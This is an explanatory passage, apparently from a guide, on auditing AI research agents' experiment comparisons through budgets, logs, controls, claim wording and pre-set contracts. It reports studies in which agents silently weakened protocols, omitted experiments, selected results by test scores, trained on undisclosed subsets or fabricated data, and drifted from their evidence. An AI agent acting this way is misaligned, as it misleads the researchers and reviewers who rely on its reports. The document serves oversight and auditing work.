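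The comparison between AblateCell and RepoMaster was unequal. AblateCell had a knowledge base about this field, while RepoMaster had none and got only one attempt at each task. Removing the knowledge base brought the two systems' resources closer, and AblateCell still completed 70.2% of tasks, 36.9 percentage points more than RepoMaster. The knowledge base accounts for the other 18.7 points of AblateCell's lead.

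AblateCell's results also show why the metric needs to be fixed in advance. In one program, removing a component that passes information between related genes raised the mean squared error by 89.7% but lowered the correlation between predictions and measurements by only 0.012, or about 1.2%. Xia and colleagues describe this component as overwhelmingly critical. But they list correlation as their primary metric and call a component critical if removing it changes that metric by at least 5%, so this one would not count as critical under their rule.

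### When the full set costs too much

A common objection is that few teams can afford every control. In the example of B and E, the original two runs took 24,000 steps. These are the additional costs, in a sensible order:

| Control | Additional steps |
|---|---|
| E at 10,000 steps, one run | 10,000 |
| B at 14,000 steps, one run | 14,000 |
| Five more seeds for each method at 14,000 steps | 140,000 |
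| One component ablation at 14,000 steps, six seeds | 84,000 |

Running the whole list takes about ten times as much compute as the original comparison, but the agent may not need all of it. If B had reached 3.08 at 14,000 steps, the gap would have closed, and there would have been little reason to run an ablation. The agent therefore starts with the two controls that need the least compute, and runs the ablation only after repeated seeds have confirmed E's advantage.

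AblateCell scores each ablation by the size of its effect minus 0.01 per GPU-hour. When choosing what to run next, it favours kinds of ablation that have scored well so far but still tries others. When Xia and colleagues replaced this rule with random choice, the share of important components that the agent found fell from 93.3% to 53.3%. The rule suits finding influential components, but for testing a claim it makes more sense to favour the control with the highest chance of overturning the claim per GPU-hour, even if its expected effect is zero.

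Controls take less compute on smaller models. Halving both the parameters and the training tokens cuts the computation to about a quarter, so 12 versions use as much compute as three full-sized runs. But results from small runs can be wrong, as E's loss at 10,000 steps and Wijaya's five-minute tests show. Running the controls at two or three small scales is safer because it shows whether the advantage grows or shrinks with size. The baseline, the full method and the most important ablation still need a run at full size.

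Some controls are too expensive at any scale. Confirming E's disadvantage of 0.02 at 10,000 steps would take 36 seeds per method, or 720,000 steps in total. An agent that leaves out a control can still report its result, but with a weaker claim:

| Control left out | Claim that remains |
|---|---|
| Budget-only control | E with 14,000 steps beat B with 10,000 |
| New method at the baseline's budget | E beats B at 14,000 steps, with no claim about shorter runs |
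| Component ablations | E's changes help in combination |
| Repeated seeds | One run of E had a lower loss than one run of B |

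## Auditing an agent's finished comparison

An auditor starts after the agent has finished its experiments, and may have enough compute for only one or two more runs. Most of the work is therefore reading the records to find out how much compute, data and tuning each arm received. The auditor then uses the available compute for the run most likely to overturn the claim.

### The audit procedure

Suppose an agent's paper on the invented methods A and B states in its abstract that "method A lowers the loss by 0.08". An audit of that claim has six steps:

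1. Extract each causal claim. List every sentence that credits a gain to a method or component, including those in the abstract and captions. Verbs such as "improves" and "lowers" usually mark one. Note the two arms, the metric and the size of the gain. The sentence about A is a mechanism claim, so it needs equal budgets.
2. Find the runs behind both arms. Trace each number to a results file, then to the run that produced it and the version of the code it used. If the baseline's score came from a published paper, there is no run to compare, and someone has to run the baseline first. In this example, both scores lead to single runs.
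3. Rebuild the realised budgets. Fill in the budget record for each arm, then compare the two arms' code and settings line by line, because a training log may not mention an extra data file or a majority vote at test time. Here, A trained for 14,000 steps and B for 10,000.
4. Look for discarded runs. Compare the harness's launch log with the runs in the paper. Other signs are gaps in the run numbers, deleted folders in the version history, and GPU-hours that no reported run accounts for. A had 12 runs, of which three failed and eight went unreported. B had one.
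5. Rerun the cheapest decisive control. A control is decisive if one of its plausible results would change the verdict. Running B for 14,000 steps takes about 2.8 GPU-hours, a tenth of what A's runs used, and gives a loss of 3.13. Giving B nine such runs, to match A's completed trials, would take about 25 GPU-hours.
6. Accept, narrow or reject the claim. Accept it if the gain survives at equal budgets. Narrow it if a weaker statement about the same runs is still true, and reject it if no such statement is left. Here the auditor narrows the claim, because both scores are genuine but longer training explains most of the gap.

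If the records for steps 2 to 4 are missing, none of these verdicts fits. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies such claims as unverifiable, since a missing record does not prove a claim wrong.

### Wording the claim

The table shows how to word the claim about A for different amounts of evidence. The first three rows follow the example, and the others show claims that further runs could support.

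| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The paper alone | The paper reports a loss of 3.12 for A and 3.20 for B, with unknown budgets. |
| Records for both arms | A reached 3.12 in the best of nine completed 14,000-step runs. B reached 3.20 in one 10,000-step run. |
| One run of B at 14,000 steps | Longer training explains most of the 0.08 gap. A's remaining lead of 0.01 could come from chance or extra trials. |
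| Equal tuning and 16 new seeds per method, with A still ahead | With equal tuning and 14,000 steps, A's average loss was 0.01 lower than B's. |
| The same, plus an ablation that removes the lead | A's new component lowers the loss by about 0.01 in 14,000-step runs of this model on this data. |
| Equal tuning and 16 new seeds per method, with no lead | The tests found no advantage for A at equal budgets. |

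The formula in the previous section gives 16 seeds when the lead and the seed noise are both 0.01.

A few rules cover most cases:

- Put the budgets in the same sentence as the gain if they differ.
- Use "reached" or "scored" for a package claim, and keep "improves" and "because of" for claims that a matched control supports.
- Say whether a score is an average or the best of several runs, and give the number of runs.
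- Name the training length, model size and dataset.
- Change the wording everywhere the claim appears.

The last rule is easy to break. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that can work alone or let a scientist choose the hypothesis for each round. In predicting how mutations affect proteins, the version with a scientist reached a median rank correlation of 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous version. But the version with a scientist also used a more capable model to write and run code in 8 of its 11 rounds, and the research budgets differed. The discussion section says that, because of these differences, the advantage can't be attributed solely to the scientist, but the introduction presents the result as support for research led by scientists without that qualification.

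### Checking a paper against its records

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much execution records help an automated auditor. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2026. It examined two research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four pitfalls:

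- Choosing benchmarks that make the method look good.
- Leaking test data into training.
- Misusing metrics.
- Post hoc selection, which means running several experiments and choosing what to report by the test scores.

The auditor was a language model with written detection rules for each pitfall. It classified 53.7% of the examples correctly when given only the paper, barely better than guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 81.5% (n = 200, p < 0.0001 for the increase).

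The test set was balanced between faulty and clean examples, and some of the faults were artificial. Poor benchmark choices and post hoc selection occurred naturally in the agents' work. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so the researchers induced them by altering normal runs, for example by inserting code or changing intermediate results. Dataset fabrication included both natural and induced cases. Induced faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so accuracy on real papers could differ from 81.5%.

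Applying the result to budgets is an inference, because none of the four pitfalls is an unequal budget. The inference is plausible, since step counts and discarded trials are usually in the logs and often missing from the paper. Dataset fabrication comes closest because it includes training on part of the data without disclosing it, which makes a comparison unequal if only one arm does it. Both agents frequently trained on undisclosed subsets or made up synthetic data.

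The study also shows why an auditor needs to see discarded results. Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection procedure five candidate results, ranked by their training and validation scores, then reversed only the order of the test scores. The rate at which Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist chose the worst candidate almost half the time. An auditor could not tell that test scores had influenced the choice from a paper that reports only the chosen candidate.

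Queen and colleagues tested whether auditors could find planted false claims. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the full records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

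The eight types of alteration included changed numbers, inflated effects and misstated methods, but not unequal budgets. This auditor would probably catch a paper that claims equal training time when the logged times differ. A paper that leaves out the budgets is harder to catch, because nothing in it contradicts the records. In a parallel test on another agent's report, one alteration removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors given this case missed the problem, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments, as evidence of an unequal budget often is.

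The same researchers ran a study with eight people, who had an hour to find errors in a paper containing 36 planted ones. Four people had the paper, the code, the agent's saved records and an audit agent that could answer questions about them. They found 3.50 planted errors each on average. The other four had only the paper and code and averaged 0.25.

The audit agent may not account for all of this fourteenfold difference, because the second group also lacked the saved records and was not allowed to use any AI tools. An ordinary coding assistant might have narrowed the difference. Even with the audit agent, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

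*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* compared two kinds of automated review on the 117 papers from its test environment, ResearchArena. In the first, a reviewer read only the paper. In the second, the three agents that had written the papers each reviewed every paper and also inspected the code, logs and results. Average scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower in the second review, on a ten-point scale. However, the two reviews used different reviewers, so some of the drop may reflect stricter reviewers.

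A ResearchArena reviewer could catch an unequal budget, because one of the six questions about experimental rigour in the instructions is whether comparisons used the same data and compute. That question does not mention tuning. The comparison of A and B would pass all the mandatory integrity checks, which cover other matters, such as whether the numbers match the results files and whether the code implements the described method.

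### Contracts set before the experiment

A comparison is easier to audit if the agent had to commit to its baselines, budgets and checks before the first run. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system in which an agent reproduces a published experiment under a contract set in advance. The contract lists the original paper's claims, datasets, baselines and metrics, and limits GPU-hours and the time for each stage. Afterwards, the system checks the numbers, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code.

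Of 30 reproductions, 13 passed every check. In 16, the agent left out part of the experiment, and in 6 it silently weakened the protocol, for instance by training for fewer epochs. Some runs had several faults. A run would also pass if the checks could not detect its faults, so the number of sound runs may be lower than 13.

ABE-Ralph can catch an unequal budget when one arm departs from the published protocol. In one run, the agent could not download the pretrained weights for PEGASUS, a summarisation model, so it trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then did worse than two competing models, the reverse of the published result. The audit identified the missing pretraining and marked the comparison as invalid.

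The contract's limits would not catch the inequality between A and B, because they cap resource use without requiring the arms to match. One example contract allows 2.0 hours for training and evaluating the baseline and 2.5 hours for the proposed method. That difference may be harmless, because the baseline is a keyword-search formula that needs no training. But the same contract format would allow the difference for two neural networks. A new method also has no published protocol for reference.

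XCIENTIST, a research agent from Wang and colleagues, keeps records linking each claim to its sources, code and experiments. Its validation contracts specify the baseline, the permitted changes and the outputs that each stage must produce, and separate checkers inspect those outputs before the next stage begins. The aim is to prevent claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its evidence. This happens, for example, when the agent credits a result to an addition to an existing model but actually tested a replacement for that model.

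The researchers audited XCIENTIST and three other agents on three tasks. They checked whether the cited evidence supported the idea, whether the code matched the idea, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. XCIENTIST's drift rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, compared with 10.0% to 100% for the other agents. These rates combine confirmed mismatches with claims that the auditors could not verify. The counts for experiments and conclusions, the link most relevant to budgets, separate the two:

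| | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatch | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| Three other agents combined | 171 | 6 | 52 |

Most of XCIENTIST's advantage therefore came from keeping better records. There were too few confirmed mismatches to show that its conclusions were more often correct.

XCIENTIST's rules come closest to requiring equal budgets. A claim can credit a component only if the agent has run a matched comparison. Otherwise, the claim must cover only the complete system. For example, XCIENTIST designed a memory system for language-model agents that raised an answer-quality score from 0.306 to 0.391. Wang and colleagues limited what they attributed to individual components because some had no ablation. This rule would catch an unequal budget if it defined "matched" to include training steps, data, tuning and inference compute. In practice, it could require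 the amounts actually used to agree within a few percent for each of these, and otherwise allow only claims about the complete system.

### What logs cannot show

Logs are better evidence of what an agent ran than of whether the comparison was fair. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that current logs record searches and code but do not link each claim to its evidence, which makes it hard to check whether the baselines were fair. Some advantages also leave no record:

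- Pilot runs outside the harness: A person or agent may have tried out ideas on another machine before logging began. One sign is a first logged configuration with oddly precise settings that already work well. Scheduler and billing records for the whole account may reveal some of these runs.
- Knowledge in the model or prompt: A complete log includes any hints in the prompt, but not what the language model learned in training. It may know the best settings for one method and not for another. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by inventing a new task, in which hidden rules classify sequences of coloured shapes.
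- Earlier tuning of inherited code: An agent's logs do not cover the trials behind an old default. The section on tuning gives two comparisons that can show whether those trials matter.

An audit report should state which machines, accounts and dates the logs cover. An auditor who finds no discarded runs in the harness's log can report that, but usually can't rule out discarded runs outside it.

### Who should audit

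The research agent can do the first steps itself, but its approval is weak evidence. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a reviewer agent often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it checks whether the paper is consistent and misses mistakes made earlier. An auditor should get the original logs and code instead of the agent's summary of them. It also helps to audit with a different model, as Queen and colleagues did when they used GPT models to look for false claims that Claude models had written.

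The auditor should not be able to change the evidence. ResearchArena's reviewers had read-only access to the files. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents can also rerun analyses in a mode that keeps the original records read-only and saves new work in a separate folder.

Automated auditors miss some faults and flag some clean comparisons. The accuracy and F1 score (0.81) that Luo and colleagues report imply that their auditor, with full records, caught roughly 79% of the faults and wrongly flagged roughly 16% of the clean examples. Half of their examples were faulty. If only a tenth of real comparisons were faulty, nearly two-thirds of the auditor's flags would be false alarms. A flag is therefore a reason to check the runs before rejecting the claim.

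Reviewers can also disagree about how serious the problems are. On the same 117 ResearchArena papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69. With a fixed score threshold, many papers would pass or fail depending on which agent reviewed them.

Budgets are easier to audit than overall quality, because most of the work is counting. An ordinary script can add up steps, tokens, trials and GPU-hours for each arm, and a language model can help find the relevant files and code differences. A person should then check the evidence and decide the verdict. In the DiscoveryAgent study, an audit agent reported a numerical error, and a participant challenged it by pointing to a figure in the paper. The agent withdrew the accusation after recognising that the two numbers measured different quantities.

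### Requiring full logs at publication

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper by an autonomous research agent. The low cost of such papers strengthens their case. The 117 ResearchArena papers cost about $9 each to produce, so agents can write papers much faster than reviewers can repeat the experiments. This requirement would also encourage developers to keep records from the start, when doing so is easiest.

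The evidence for requiring logs as well as code is less direct. Luo and colleagues gave their auditor both, so their result doesn't show how much the logs added. But logs can reveal budget differences that code doesn't. The code for A and B would show 14,000 steps against 10,000, but only a log would show that A had 11 other runs.

Full logs take up storage and can expose private data or details of a company's proprietary system. Publishing them can also harm later research, which is why Ferreira and colleagues did not make their language-model logs public. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the problems of storage and proprietary systems, and suggest that AI auditors can handle the volume of material.

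A less demanding requirement would be enough for most of a budget audit. Authors could publish the budget record and a list of every run, with its settings, start time, duration, outcome and score. They could give reviewers the full logs in confidence and publish a hash of them, so that anyone who later received the logs could confirm that they had not changed. For A and B, the public list would have only 13 rows, but it would show both the extra steps and the unreported runs. Reviewers would still need the full logs to check the agent's prompts for hints, which the list would not show.
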